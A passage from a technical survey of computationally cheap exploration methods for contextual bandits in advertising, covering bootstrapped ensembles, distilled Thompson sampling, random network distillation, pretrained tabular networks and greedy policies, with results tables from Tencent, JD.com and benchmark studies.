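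All $M$ networks now train on the same real records. They differ only in their starting weights, the order of the records and the fake records, so the argument from resampling no longer applies. The amount of fake data also changes. If an ad appears at most once per buffer and $\alpha = 1$, its $k$-th impression adds a fake click with probability $1/k$, so the expected number of fake clicks is 4.5 after 50 impressions and 9.8 after 10,000. The version with a stored history keeps this number near one. The streaming version therefore explores new ads more than a Beta(1, 1) prior would imply, although later training gradually overwrites the effect of early fake clicks.

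### The Tencent simulations

Pan and colleagues tested GuideBoot on simulators built from five days of logs from two Tencent sites, A and B. A separate model of user behaviour supplied the click rate for each visitor and ad pair, and the simulator drew clicks at random from those rates. The runs lasted 4.5 million rounds on site A and 14.7 million on site B. Every method with several networks used five. The table gives the average reward (the click rate) over ten runs.

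| Method | A, stored history | B, stored history | A, stream | B, stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuideBoot | 0.0280 | 0.0248 | 0.0317 | 0.0270 |
| Bootstrap | 0.0264 | 0.0239 | 0.0302 | 0.0262 |
| One network with beta draws | 0.0262 | 0.0238 | 0.0295 | 0.0266 |
| Epsilon-greedy, decaying | 0.0260 | 0.0231 | 0.0293 | 0.0261 |
| Giro | 0.0249 | 0.0230 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Dropout | 0.0245 | 0.0221 | 0.0297 | 0.0258 |
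| One network with count-based UCB | 0.0222 | 0.0220 | 0.0243 | 0.0237 |

With a stored history, GuideBoot got 6 percent more clicks than the plain bootstrap on site A and 4 percent more on site B. These differences are large compared with the variation between runs. GuideBoot also had the lowest regret in a simpler test with 25 actions and a logistic reward model, beating GLM-UCB and Thompson sampling.

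The third row of the table weakens the case for moving uncertainty into training. That method trains one network, uses its prediction as the mean of a beta distribution whose spread depends on the number of impressions, and draws a click rate from that distribution for each candidate. A decision takes $K$ forward passes and $K$ random draws, hardly more work than a greedy decision, and training takes a fifth of the work. With a stored history, the method did almost as well as the plain bootstrap. On site B's stream, it did better than the plain bootstrap, and GuideBoot beat it by only 1.5 percent. So one network and a table of counts, with the uncertainty handled at decision time, achieved most of what GuideBoot did.

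The way the system updated its networks affected the click rate more than its exploration method did. On site A, decaying epsilon-greedy had a 13 percent higher click rate when it learned from the stream instead of the stored history. When both methods used a stored history, GuideBoot's click rate was 8 percent higher than that of decaying epsilon-greedy. Pan and colleagues attribute the benefit of streaming to changes in visitors and ads over time, which make recent data more useful.

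Another limitation is that Pan and colleagues could not run a live test and relied on simulated clicks. If the model of user behaviour was trained on the same logs, it would be least reliable for ads that the sites rarely showed, the ones exploration is meant to evaluate.

The paper also reports no decision times, and its conclusion about GuideBoot's speed is inferred from the number of forward passes. Zhu and Van Roy's timings support the inference, since their ensemble selected actions as quickly as an epsilon-greedy network.

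### How many models are enough

Five networks can represent only a few levels of doubt. If each network independently favoured ad B with probability 0.25, the probability with which Thompson sampling chooses it, there would be a 24 percent chance that none of the five favoured it. The system would then not show ad B until further training led at least one network to favour it. Pan and colleagues use five networks because earlier bootstrap studies found that number sufficient, and they do not test others.

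*Ensemble Sampling* (2017) shows that a large enough ensemble loses little per round relative to Thompson sampling. Experience suggests that a moderate number of models can work. *An Analysis of Ensemble Sampling* (2022) reports that ensembles of 30 models or fewer beat other leading methods in many practical problems.

For linear models, theory gives much larger ensemble sizes. *Sharp analysis of linear ensemble sampling* (2026) proves that an ensemble whose size grows as $d\log T$ matches the regret bound of Thompson sampling, ignoring logarithmic factors. According to *Linear Ensemble Sampling with Smaller Ensembles* (Hwang and Oh, 2026), it also proves that ensembles of at most $d/2$ models can have regret proportional to $T$ on some problems. Hwang and Oh reduce the sufficient size by giving all the models new random noise whenever the data have changed substantially. With 30 features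 and 10,000 rounds, they used 178 models instead of 553 and got comparable regret. The whole run took 0.18 seconds instead of 0.26.

The posterior of a linear model has a formula, so even an ensemble of 178 models is an indirect way to represent it. The ensemble holds 5,340 weights, while exact Thompson sampling needs a triangular factor with 465 entries. *Ensemble sampling for linear bandits* (2023) acknowledges that ensembles have no clear advantage in the linear case.

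Deep networks have no such formula, so ensembles are more useful for them, but the linear results do not show how many networks are enough. If the lower bound applied to the 128 features in the advertising network's last hidden layer, five networks would be far too few in the worst case. The Tencent results suggest that real advertising data require fewer networks than the worst case does.

### Adding noise to every past reward

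Jia and colleagues get random behaviour from a single network. After each round, their method adds fresh Gaussian noise to every past reward, trains the network on the altered rewards and then acts greedily. The noise mostly averages out where the system has plenty of data, but it moves the prediction where data is scarce, which can lead the system to try an action.

A model with one weight shows how close this comes to posterior sampling. In the earlier example, three observations with feature 1 and rewards 1, 2 and 3 gave a posterior with mean 1.5 and variance 0.25. Suppose we add standard Gaussian noise $z_i$ to each reward and also replace the prior mean of zero with a standard Gaussian number $z_0$. The best-fitting weight is then

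$$\theta' = \frac{1 + 2 + 3 + z_1 + z_2 + z_3 + z_0}{4},$$

which has mean 1.5 and variance $4/16 = 0.25$, so it is an exact draw from the posterior. Without $z_0$, the variance is only $3/16$. Before any data arrive it would be zero, and the system would have no reason to explore. Jia and colleagues get round this by trying every action once at the start, which is harder when new ads keep arriving.

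Decisions take the same computation as with a greedy policy, and the system stores only one network. In Jia and colleagues' simulations, the method's regret was similar to that of NeuralUCB and Neural Thompson Sampling with their full matrices. The method has the same type of regret bound, of order $\tilde d\sqrt{T}$ for very wide networks, and doesn't need a diagonal approximation, which would invalidate the bound.

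Training is the difficulty, because the method as analysed retrains on the whole history after every round, which Jia and colleagues say takes a prohibitive amount of computation. For the advertising network, a single pass over a million records takes about 13 seconds at ten billion multiply-adds a second. A system could retrain once an hour, but it would use the same noisy network for every visitor during that hour, whereas an ensemble has $M$ networks to choose from.

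*Provable Anytime Ensemble Sampling Algorithms in Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* (Sun, Wang and Xu, 2025) combines the two ideas. Its method, Neural-ES, trains $M$ networks on noisy rewards but draws the noise for each observation only once per network. With ten networks and 10,000 rounds, it draws 100,000 random numbers, compared with about 50 million for Jia and colleagues' method. In tests, the two methods took a similar time to choose actions, and Neural-ES updated considerably faster. But Sun and colleagues ran the networks' updates in parallel, so the elapsed time does not measure the total computation.

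Neural-ES was the first neural ensemble method with a high-probability regret bound. The bound is of order $\tilde d^{3/2}\sqrt{T}$, slightly weaker than that of Jia and colleagues, and requires a fixed set of actions. It also requires an ensemble whose size grows as $K\log T$. With the 50 actions ($K$) and 10,000 rounds ($T$) in the experiments, that is about 460 networks before any constant factor, but Sun and colleagues used ten. The required network width, like NeuralUCB's, includes a factor of $T^7$, which is $10^{28}$ here, but their networks had 20 units per layer.

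### A separate training run for each draw

The sample-then-optimize method of Dai and colleagues, which trains a new network for every draw, randomises the starting weights instead of the rewards. With random starting weights $\theta_0$ and the fixed random function mentioned earlier, the system ranks candidates by

$$f_\theta(x) + g_{\theta_0}(x)^\top\theta_0',$$

where $g_{\theta_0}(x)$ is the network's gradient at its starting weights and $\theta_0'$ is a second set of random weights, with those in the last layer set to zero. Only $\theta$ changes in training.

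Even with the uncertainty moved into training, these decisions are slower than greedy ones because the system still has to compute the added term for every candidate. This requires a pass through the starting network while tracking the effect of $\theta_0'$. A decision takes up to four times the arithmetic of a greedy one and needs three sets of weights in memory.

When Dai and colleagues tuned two types of tree-based model, the method found better settings than an ensemble without the added function. On a simulated problem, the plain ensemble explored less in regions without data and never found the best point.

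The theoretical guarantee again does not cover the method as used in practice. For finite networks, it applies only to a variant that fits a linear model to the network's gradients at initialization, and it requires a width of order $T^{24}$, where $T$ is the number of trials. For the 50 trials in one test, that is about $6 \times 10^{40}$ units per layer, but the experiments mostly used 256. The linear variant did worse than the full method when tuning the tree-based models, probably because it cannot learn features.

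| Method | Arithmetic per decision, relative to greedy | Sets of weights in memory | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap or GuideBoot | 1 | $M$ | $M$ networks, updated in batches |
| Noisy rewards (Jia and colleagues) | 1 | 1 | One network, retrained on all data with new noise |
| Neural-ES (Sun and colleagues) | 1 | $M$ | $M$ networks, with one noise value per observation for each |
| Sample-then-optimize (Dai and colleagues) | Up to 4 | 3 | One full training run per draw |

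*Bootstrap-Conditioned Action Selection with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) avoids retraining. It uses a fixed, pretrained network that takes past data as part of its input, and resamples those data to make the predictions vary. The network must process each resample before it can score a candidate, so this approach replaces training $M$ networks with extra forward computation. Unless the system prepared the resamples in advance, it would have to do that computation while the visitor waits.

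## Distilling or pretraining the uncertainty into one network

An ensemble chooses actions as quickly as a greedy policy, but the system has to train and store $M$ networks. Distillation, which means training one fast network to reproduce the output of a slower procedure, avoids this storage. It works with any procedure for computing the posterior, however slow, because the system runs that procedure between decisions and uses only the copy when a visitor arrives. The copy is never exact, and its errors can change which actions the system tries. Some recent methods instead use a pretrained network that takes the past data as input. This network needs no training between decisions but far more computation at each one.

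### Copying the choices of Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling draws a model and then finds that model's best action, and both steps can be slow. Drawing from a large model takes time, and finding the best action can mean solving a hard optimisation problem, as in systems that match many advertisers to many users at once. Distilled Thompson Sampling, by Namkoong and colleagues, does both steps offline. After each batch of data, the system does the following.

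1. It updates the posterior, using any method.
2. For each of many contexts, it draws 2,048 models and records how often each action comes out best.
3. It trains a policy network, which takes a context and outputs a probability for each action, to match those frequencies.
4. Until the next batch, it runs the policy network once per visitor and draws an action from the output.

The third step trains the network to minimise the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the simulated frequencies and its output. In the earlier example with two ads, Thompson sampling chose the new ad 18 percent of the time. With 2,048 draws, the simulated frequency would usually be within about one percentage point of that, and the network would learn to output probabilities near 0.18 for the new ad and 0.82 for the other.

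The contexts in the second step need no rewards, so a company can use the records of all its customers, including those who have never seen an ad. The simulation can also be quick with a linear model, because the same 2,048 draws can be reused for every context. With 20 actions and 17 features, 50,000 contexts would take about 35 billion multiply-adds, or 3.5 seconds at ten billion a second.

### The regret bound and its imitation error

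Let $\pi_t^{TS}$ be the choice probabilities of Thompson sampling in round $t$, given the data so far, and let $\pi_t$ be those of the policy network. For linear models, Namkoong and colleagues prove that regret averaged over the prior satisfies

$$\mathbf{E}[R(T)] \le C\,d\sqrt{T}\log T + L\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sqrt{2\,\mathbf{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t^{TS}\,\|\,\pi_t)\big]},$$

where $C$ is a constant and $L$ limits the size of the expected rewards. The first term is the kind of bound that exact Thompson sampling has. The second is the imitation error, which adds up over the rounds. If the divergence stayed at 0.0001, for example, it would add about $0.014L$ per round, or $141L$ over 10,000 rounds.

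More contexts reduce the imitation error, provided the policy network is flexible enough. Namkoong and colleagues state that with $N$ contexts the total error over $T$ rounds is of order $T/\sqrt{N}$. However, they prove only that the divergence falls as $1/\sqrt{N}$, and the regret bound contains the square root of the divergence, so the proved rate is $T/N^{1/4}$. With 100 million contexts and 100 rounds, the proved rate gives 1 and the stated rate gives 0.01, before constants. They justify a small $T$ by pointing out that internet companies typically update a model tens or hundreds of times, not millions.

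The bound covers average regret because it assumes that the prior correctly describes how reward functions arise. The posterior is then correct whichever policy gathered the data, so an imperfect copy in one round does not corrupt what the network has to copy in the next. This argument does not hold for a single fixed reward function. Suppose Thompson sampling gives a new ad a probability of one in a thousand, but the policy network gives it one in a million. The KL divergence is only about 0.006. If the ad is the best one, the system will take about a million rounds to first show it, instead of a thousand, and will lose some reward in every round until then. This case has a weight of only one in a thousand in the average over the prior. Namkoong and colleagues conjecture that in the worst case small early errors can compound until regret grows in proportion to $T$.

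### The latency table

Namkoong and colleagues tested the method on the mushroom and wheel problems, on a choice among 20 doses of the blood thinner warfarin, and on Facebook's choice of quality settings for uploaded videos. In each case the distilled policy had about the same regret as the version of Thompson sampling it copied. The table gives the time, in milliseconds, to choose one action on a server processor.

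| Policy | Mushroom (2 actions) | Wheel (5) | Video (7) | Warfarin (20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy network | 0.242 | 0.228 | 0.231 | 0.232 |
| Linear Thompson sampling | 0.715 | 1.142 | 1.575 | 3.963 |
| NeuralLinear | 0.826 | 1.492 | 1.931 | 4.814 |
| Bootstrapped networks | 0.235 | 0.235 | 0.236 | 0.226 |
| Distilled linear | 0.184 | 0.178 | 0.169 | 0.175 |
| Distilled NeuralLinear | 0.186 | 0.179 | 0.169 | 0.175 |
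| Distilled bootstrap | 0.190 | 0.178 | 0.175 | 0.179 |

On the warfarin problem, distillation made linear Thompson sampling 23 times faster and NeuralLinear 28 times faster. It made the bootstrapped networks only about 20 percent faster, since they already ran one network per decision. Its main benefit for them is lower memory use, because one policy network replaces ten reward networks. The distilled policies were even faster than the greedy network. Both need a similar amount of arithmetic, so implementation details probably explain the difference.

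The large time savings from distillation depend on linear Thompson sampling and NeuralLinear keeping a separate posterior for each action, so that each warfarin decision required 20 draws. Each extra action added roughly 0.2 milliseconds to linear Thompson sampling. With a shared posterior, one draw would be enough, and a decision would probably take about half a millisecond. Distillation would then make decisions about three times faster, instead of 23 times. Preparing the draws between requests would save most of the same time without a second network.

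Every entry in the table is under five milliseconds, well within the shortest deadline that Google usually sets for bidders. Distillation is therefore most useful when Thompson sampling is much slower than it was here, as with a deep posterior or a hard optimisation problem, or when the processor is weak. Namkoong and colleagues emphasise mobile phones, many of which have little memory and processors far slower than a server's.

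### Fixed lists of actions

The policy network has one output per action, so it can score a whole list of ads in one forward pass, while a reward model that takes an ad's features as input needs $K$ passes. But a fixed list suits advertising poorly because a new ad has no output until the system extends and retrains the network. A reward model can score the new ad from its features right away.

The network would also need the list of eligible ads as input, because ads can become ineligible and rescaling the remaining probabilities can give the wrong result. Suppose ads A and B are equally likely to be the best, and ad C is a slightly worse copy of B. Thompson sampling chooses A and B half the time each and never chooses C. If B's budget runs out, it would choose C about half the time, but rescaling the network's output would show A to every visitor. The simulated choices would have to cover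 many different lists of eligible ads.

When actions are continuous, such as bid amounts, a network can generate the action instead of choosing from a list. The KL divergence is awkward here because it becomes infinite if the network can never produce an action that Thompson sampling might choose. Namkoong and colleagues suggest the Wasserstein distance instead, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. A bid that is off by a cent then counts as a small error. They prove a regret bound for this version too, but all their experiments use short lists of actions.

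The system also learns only in batches. In the experiments, it updated the policy after every 1,000 contexts, or every 100 for warfarin, and each update required new simulated choices and 2,000 training steps. The policy keeps exploring between updates, but a click on a new ad doesn't change the policy until the next update.

### Copying a variance at JD.com

Choice probabilities do not show how uncertain the rewards are. If a network outputs one half for each of two ads, the posterior it copies might be concentrated on the ads being equally good, or it might contain no information about either ad. A UCB policy, or a system that picks which chatbot responses to send for rating, needs the uncertainty itself.

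*Uncertainty Modeling for Multi-Objective RTA Interception with Distillation Acceleration* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) distils a variance for the Chinese retailer JD.com. The company receives hundreds of billions of requests a day to advertise on other sites, and it blocks those that look fraudulent or worthless. Its model predicts whether a request will lead to a click, a visit, an item in the shopping basket and a purchase. The system first lets through the requests with the most uncertain predictions, then those with the highest predictions, and blocks the rest.

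The original model estimates its uncertainty by fitting a Gaussian to the weights that the network passes through during training, drawing about eleven sets of weights from it and measuring how much their predictions vary. The distilled model has two outputs for each outcome, one trained on the real labels and the other on the original model's variance. Zhao and colleagues rescale the variances so that their average equals the average label, because otherwise the training signal from the labels would outweigh the signal from the variances. They can do this because the system only uses uncertainty to rank requests.

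The distilled model processed a batch in 9.86 percent of the original's time, slightly more than the one-eleventh expected from the number of passes. It ranked requests by uncertainty less accurately at the most uncertain end than at the least uncertain end. For clicks, more than 80 percent of the requests in its least uncertain tenth were also in the original's, but only about 60 percent of those in its most uncertain tenth were, compared with 10 percent expected by chance. The most uncertain requests matter most for exploration, so the distilled model was least accurate where a bandit would rely on it. The ranking was even less accurate for rarer outcomes such as purchases.

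A copy also reproduces the original's faults. For clicks, the original's uncertainty was highest when the predicted probability was near one half, which is where the outcome of a single request is noisiest. Zhao and colleagues' formula for this uncertainty contains the click probability and the network's local gradient but no count of observations, so the measure may mix noise with epistemic uncertainty. For purchases, which are very rare, the uncertainty correlated at 0.93 with the predicted probability and so added almost no information. The system uses the uncertainty about clicks instead.

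In a week-long test on 5 percent of live traffic, the new system reduced the click fraud rate by 3.59 percent and raised the share of clicks that led to a conversion by 4.01 percent. The number of converted users fell by 0.72 percent. The baseline was JD.com's previous blocking method, so the test does not isolate the effect of distillation or uncertainty.

The distilled model scores traffic in the background and updates a blacklist every hour. The live system only looks up each request in that list, so no request waits for the model. The company needed distillation because eleven passes for every request would have taken too much total computation, not because they would have delayed decisions.

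### Estimating an ensemble's variance without an ensemble

The JD.com method needs a slow model to copy, but *Contextual Similarity Distillation* (Zanger, Van der Vaart and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to estimate the variance of an ensemble without building the ensemble. The idea comes from the earlier formulas for a Gaussian process, which also describe an infinite ensemble of infinitely wide networks with suitable random starting functions.

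The mean is $c(x)^\top C^{-1}r$, and the variance is $k(x,x) - c(x)^\top C^{-1}c(x)$. If we replace the past rewards $r$ in the mean with $c(x)$, the similarities between the past inputs and the candidate $x$, we get the term subtracted in the variance. Ordinary training already computes means, so it can compute this term without inverting $C$. The system labels each past input with its similarity to $x$, trains a network on those labels, evaluates the network at $x$ and subtracts the result from $k(x,x)$.

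For example, the earlier model with one weight had three observations with feature 1, and both variances were 1. A candidate with feature 1 has similarity 1 to each observation, so all three labels are 1. The fitted weight is then $3/4$, and the prediction for the candidate is 0.75. The candidate's variance is $1 - 0.75 = 0.25$, which matches the exact posterior.

Training a new network for every candidate would be far too slow. Zanger and colleagues therefore give the network a second input, which specifies the point the similarities refer to, and train it on many pairs of inputs. At decision time, the system uses the candidate as both inputs. They describe this as a single forward pass. The formula also includes $k(x,x)$, which requires a pass through an untrained network, and the reward prediction requires a separate pass unless the networks share layers. The total number of passes still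 does not grow with the size of the ensemble.

This method is exact only when the networks are infinitely wide and the candidate is known in advance. In practice, the network has to generalise to candidates outside its training pairs, and Zanger and colleagues simplify the similarities by using only the last layer's gradients. In a bandit, the data would also keep changing.

They tested the method mainly on detecting unfamiliar images, by training networks on one of four image collections and checking whether images from the other three received higher uncertainty. A score of 100 means every unfamiliar image did, and 50 is chance. The method scored 96.6, against 94.0 for an ensemble of 15 networks, 92.3 for an ensemble of three and 85.7 for Monte Carlo dropout. Adding altered copies of the training images as second inputs raised its score to 98.2.

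The method could have beaten the ensemble of 15 because it approximates a much larger ensemble, or because it measures something else that happens to identify unfamiliar images, so these scores do not show that it reproduces an ensemble's variance. The only direct comparison is a set of plots for a two-dimensional toy problem, where the method's variance looks similar to that of 100 networks. In a maze-like video game that rewards only reaching the goal, the method was the only one tested that found the goal in every run. Zanger and colleagues did not test it on contextual bandits.

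A UCB policy could use the variances directly. Thompson sampling also needs the correlations between candidates, which the same network could in principle estimate if the system entered a different candidate in each place.

### Random network distillation

Random network distillation measures uncertainty with two extra networks. The first has fixed random weights, and the second is trained to reproduce the first one's output on the inputs in the past data. The squared error between their outputs serves as the measure of uncertainty, because the second network usually fails to match the first on unfamiliar inputs. This measure doesn't use the observed rewards. A decision takes three forward passes per candidate, one for the reward model and one for each extra network.

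Random network distillation began as a heuristic for encouraging exploration. Zanger and colleagues (2026) prove that, for infinitely wide networks, half its expected squared error equals the variance of an ensemble. Two networks in an ensemble differ at first because they have different starting weights, and training removes their difference on the training data. In random network distillation, the trained network and its fixed target start with the same kind of random difference, and training removes it in the same way. The rewards do not matter because the variance of a Gaussian process depends only on the inputs.

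Practical versions give both networks several outputs and average the squared errors. Zanger and colleagues show that with 15 outputs, half this average has the same distribution as the variance estimated from 16 separate networks. In the 2025 paper's image tests, random network distillation scored 94.4 and the ensemble of 15 scored 94.0.

An ensemble's variance is not a Bayesian posterior variance, even at infinite width, but Zanger and colleagues also find a target that corrects this, the fixed random function from the sample-then-optimize method of Dai and colleagues. Each output's error is then an exact draw from the posterior minus the posterior mean. For Thompson sampling, the system would pick one output at random, add its error on each candidate to that candidate's predicted reward, and choose the candidate with the highest total.

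One network with many outputs can supply many draws without a separate training run for each. A decision would take up to five times as much arithmetic as a greedy one, regardless of the number of outputs. Most of that arithmetic would be for the gradient-based target.

The theory again depends on infinite width. Zanger and colleagues checked it on a problem with ten training points and three input features. The gap between the errors and the ensemble's variance shrank sharply as the networks widened, already visibly at practical widths. They leave open how well the errors match the variance in finite networks that learn features.

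### Networks pretrained to do Bayesian prediction

The methods so far train a new network for each problem. A prior-data fitted network is trained only once, before anyone has the problem's data. Its designers generate a huge number of artificial datasets from a broad prior and train a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict a missing outcome from the rest of each dataset. The best predictor for this task applies Bayes' rule, so the network learns to approximate Bayesian prediction. To make a prediction, a system runs the network on its own data and a new input, without changing the weights. TabPFN and TabICL are two such networks for data in tables.

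These networks predict outcomes, but Thompson sampling needs a plausible value for the expected reward. A predicted click probability of one half does not show whether more data would change the prediction. In *PFN-TS*, Tan, Ng and colleagues (2026) recover this information by checking how much the prediction changes as the network is given more of the data.

Suppose the system runs the network on the first $n_0 = 2$ observations, then on the first 4, 8 and so on up to $n_J$. Let $D_j$ be the change in a candidate's predicted reward between sizes $n_{j-1}$ and $n_j$. The method estimates

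$$\hat V = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\frac{n_j\,n_{j-1}}{n_j - n_{j-1}}\,D_j^2$$

and draws the candidate's reward from a Gaussian centred on the latest prediction, with variance $\hat V/n_J$. The factor in front of $D_j^2$ is there because observation $i$ typically moves a prediction by an amount proportional to $1/i$, so early changes are larger. When the data double at each step, the factor equals $n_j$. If the prediction moved by 0.02 when the data grew from 256 to 512 observations, and earlier changes fit the same pattern, the standard deviation is also 0.02.

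Earlier methods of this kind ran the network after every observation. Running it only when the number of observations has doubled reduces 1,000 runs to nine. But the sampler then uses only the data available at the last run, so after 1,000 observations it ignores the most recent 488.

The system never fits a posterior, but it needs more computation at every decision as a result. With seven actions and 1,000 observations of each, one decision takes 63 evaluations, and each evaluation averages eight runs of the network in the standard setup. TabICL can store its internal representation of the past data, so each run processes only the new visitor. Even so, 10,000 rounds took a few hours on a high-end graphics card, or on the order of a second per round. Tan and colleagues call runtime the method's main limitation. Early tests suggest that one run per evaluation instead of eight would save much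 of the time with little effect on regret.

The method had the best average rank of the seven methods compared on eight datasets that Tan and colleagues turned into bandit problems, and the lowest regret on six of them. On the telescope data its regret was 998, compared with 2,083 for linear Thompson sampling and 2,031 for Neural Thompson Sampling. It did badly on the shuttle data, where its regret was 681, compared with 108 for a method based on decision trees. Most of the seven actions there give no reward for many rounds, which leaves little movement to estimate uncertainty from. When rewards were linear, linear Thompson sampling had about a quarter of the method's regret.

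A regret bound exists, but it is far more sensitive to errors than the bound for Distilled Thompson Sampling. If $\epsilon_t$ is the largest possible gap between the method's choice probabilities in round $t$ and those of exact Thompson sampling, the bound adds a term proportional to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(T-t+1)\,\epsilon_t.$$

The bound counts each error in all the remaining rounds, because one different choice can change all the data that follow. Over 10,000 rounds, a constant gap of 0.0002 makes the bound as large as the maximum possible regret.

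A one-second delay rules the method out for advertising auctions, but some systems can wait. Tan and colleagues also tested it on records from a trial of a phone app for people who drink too much. At eight every evening, the app sent each of the 349 participants a randomly chosen notification or none. With one decision per person per day, even a minute of computation would not matter, so Pan and colleagues' claim that real systems cannot accept the delay does not hold for this app.

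### Resampling the input of a pretrained network

BC-ICL, the method in *Bootstrap-Conditioned Action Selection with Tabular Foundation Models*, resamples a pretrained network's input for every decision. The table shows results for recognising 26 spoken letters. The times cover whole rounds, including any training.

| Method | Seconds per round | Total regret |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Thompson sampling | 0.36 | 4,452 |
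| Neural Thompson Sampling | 0.57 | 4,387 |
| Bootstrapped networks | 0.61 | 5,196 |
| BC-ICL with TabICL | 1.10 | 2,993 |
| BC-ICL with TabPFN | 4.02 | 3,575 |

The other methods spend much of their time updating a model, which they can do after the visitor has gone. BC-ICL has no model to update and spends nearly all its time processing the resample and scoring the actions. Using only the 2,000 past records most similar to the new visitor reduced TabICL's time to 0.65 seconds with similar regret. But the system cannot select those records until the visitor arrives, so it could not prepare such resamples in advance.

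Most of the improvement over other neural methods came from the pretrained network, not from resampling. On images of printed letters, Neural Thompson Sampling had a regret of 6,564, a greedy policy with TabPFN had 4,481, and resampling lowered that to 4,074. On the mushroom and shuttle data, the greedy version did slightly better than BC-ICL.

A company that wants both a pretrained network and fast decisions could distill PFN-TS by running it offline and training a policy network on its choices. PFN-TS draws rewards from Gaussians, so each context would need only one set of network evaluations, and drawing 2,048 samples would then take almost no time. At about a second per context, 50,000 contexts would take 14 hours on one graphics card, though batching contexts should shorten that considerably.

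## When a greedy policy is good enough

Estimating how uncertain the rewards are isn't always worthwhile, though all the methods so far assume it is. A greedy policy sometimes collects varied data without any added exploration, and then extra computation for exploration is wasted. In other problems, it keeps choosing a poor action and never finds a much better one.

### Exploration from varied contexts

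Suppose each visitor has one feature $x$, uniformly distributed from −1 to 1, and each of two ads has an expected reward of $x$ times its own weight. A greedy policy shows the ad with the larger estimated weight to visitors with positive $x$ and the other ad to visitors with negative $x$. Each ad gets half the visitors however wrong the estimates are, so the system keeps learning about both.

Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, prove a general version of this. Their condition, covariate diversity, requires a constant $\lambda_0 > 0$ such that for every vector $u$

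$$\lambda_{\min}\Big(\mathbf{E}\big[xx^\top\,\mathbf{1}\{x^\top u \ge 0\}\big]\Big) \ge \lambda_0.$$

The vector $u$ splits the visitors into two groups, and the smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\min}$ measures how much one group varies in the direction where it varies least. In the example, $\lambda_0$ is 1/6. If the condition holds, two actions have separate linear models, and some standard assumptions are met, the regret of a greedy policy grows only as $\log T$, the best possible rate. The condition guarantees each action a fixed share of the visitors, who differ enough from one another to estimate all of that action's weights.

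The bound is very loose. For 100 features spread evenly over a ball of radius 1, the coefficient of $\log T$ is about $3 \times 10^{10}$ times the noise variance, times a constant that depends on how often the two actions nearly tie.

The condition also excludes most practical linear models, because they include a constant term. The constant term can make an ad look worse for every visitor, and a greedy policy then stops showing it. Bastani and colleagues prove that without covariate diversity, or with more than two actions, a greedy policy still succeeds with some probability. But any fixed chance of failure makes average regret grow in proportion to $T$. They propose Greedy-First, which starts greedily, tests whether its estimates are converging fast enough, and switches to a standard exploring algorithm if they are not.

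*Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) shows that in linear models with sufficiently diverse contexts, a greedy policy almost matches the best Bayesian regret rate achievable by any algorithm on the same problem. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) suggests that a greedy policy needs both diverse contexts and a parametric reward function, such as a linear one, to succeed. If the only assumption is that similar inputs have similar rewards, then for almost every problem there are initial data that lead the greedy policy to regret proportional to $T$. None of these theorems covers a deep network trained in the usual way.

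Greedy policies often do well in practice. Bastani and colleagues cite a study by Bietti and others in which a greedy policy had lower regret than a wide range of bandit algorithms on more than 400 of 524 public datasets. Advertising is harder in one respect, because new ads keep arriving and each starts without data.

Chatbot training has another source of variety, because developers usually penalise a chatbot for moving too far from a reference model, as measured by KL divergence. The best policy under this penalty chooses each response with probability proportional to $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ times its probability under the reference model, where $\hat r$ is the estimated reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reference model gives two responses equal probability, and their estimated rewards are 1 and 0. With $\beta = 1$, the policy picks the second response 27 percent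 of the time, but with $\beta = 0.1$ it does so only about once in 22,000 times. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) proves that with a strong enough penalty this randomness provides all the exploration needed, for both numerical rewards and preferences between pairs. As the penalty weakens, an exploration bonus can give a better guarantee.

### Randomness from early stopping

Ordinary training can also add randomness. *RIE-Greedy* (Li, de Queiroz Casanova et al., 2025) studies boosted trees, which build a prediction by adding small decision trees one at a time. To avoid fitting noise, engineers hold back a random part of the data and stop adding trees when the error on that part no longer falls. Each refit uses a new random split, so it can end with a different number of trees and favour a different action.

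The theory covers two actions, no context and at most one tree. Without the tree, the model predicts the same reward for both actions, and the greedy policy picks one at random. With the tree, the policy picks the action with the higher average reward. Training keeps the tree only if the same action does better in both halves of the data. For large samples, the probability of rejecting the tree equals the two-sided p-value of a test for a difference between the actions.

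Suppose two ads have 60 and 50 clicks from 100 impressions each. The p-value is 0.15, so the policy chooses between them at random after about 15 percent of refits and shows the worse ad about 8 percent of the time. Thompson sampling with a uniform prior also shows it about 8 percent of the time.

The match fails when clicks are rare. Suppose ad A has ten clicks from 500 impressions and ad B has none from 50. Both halves of ad B's data show no clicks, so splitting them shows no uncertainty about it. Training rejects the tree only if all ten of ad A's clicks fall in the same half, and ad B is shown in about one decision in 1,100. Thompson sampling with a uniform prior would show it 34 percent of the time. Like plain resampling, early stopping doesn't allow for outcomes that have not yet occurred.

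Li, de Queiroz Casanova and colleagues tested a greedy policy with early stopping on simulations built from about 200,000 records of a marketing campaign that emailed customers one of 50 offers. In a simplified version with two customer features, early stopping greatly improved the greedy policy, although carefully tuned exploration methods did even better. With all 113 customer features, every method performed about the same, including the greedy policy without early stopping. The variety of customers seems to have provided enough exploration.

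When customers' preferences changed partway through a run, models with early stopping adapted faster, and adding explicit exploration helped little or not at all. In these runs, the old and new data conflicted, which made training stop earlier and so increased exploration when it was needed.

These simulations probably favoured the greedy policies. Each run began with 1,000 random decisions, about 20 per offer, so no offer started without data. A boosted-tree model also generated the rewards, which suits a learner of the same type. The researchers suggest that the idea extends to neural networks but tested only trees.

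Early stopping adds no computation at decision time, and many companies already use it. But all visitors between two refits get choices from the same model, as with Jia and colleagues' noisy rewards.

### Uncertainty from prediction errors

Zhu and Rigotti (2021), in *Deep Bandits Show-Off*, keep explicit exploration but make it almost free. Their measure, sample average uncertainty, needs two numbers per action, the number of times $n_a$ that the system has chosen it and its average squared prediction error:

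$$\tau_a^2 = \frac{1}{n_a}\sum_{i}(r_i - \hat r_i)^2.$$

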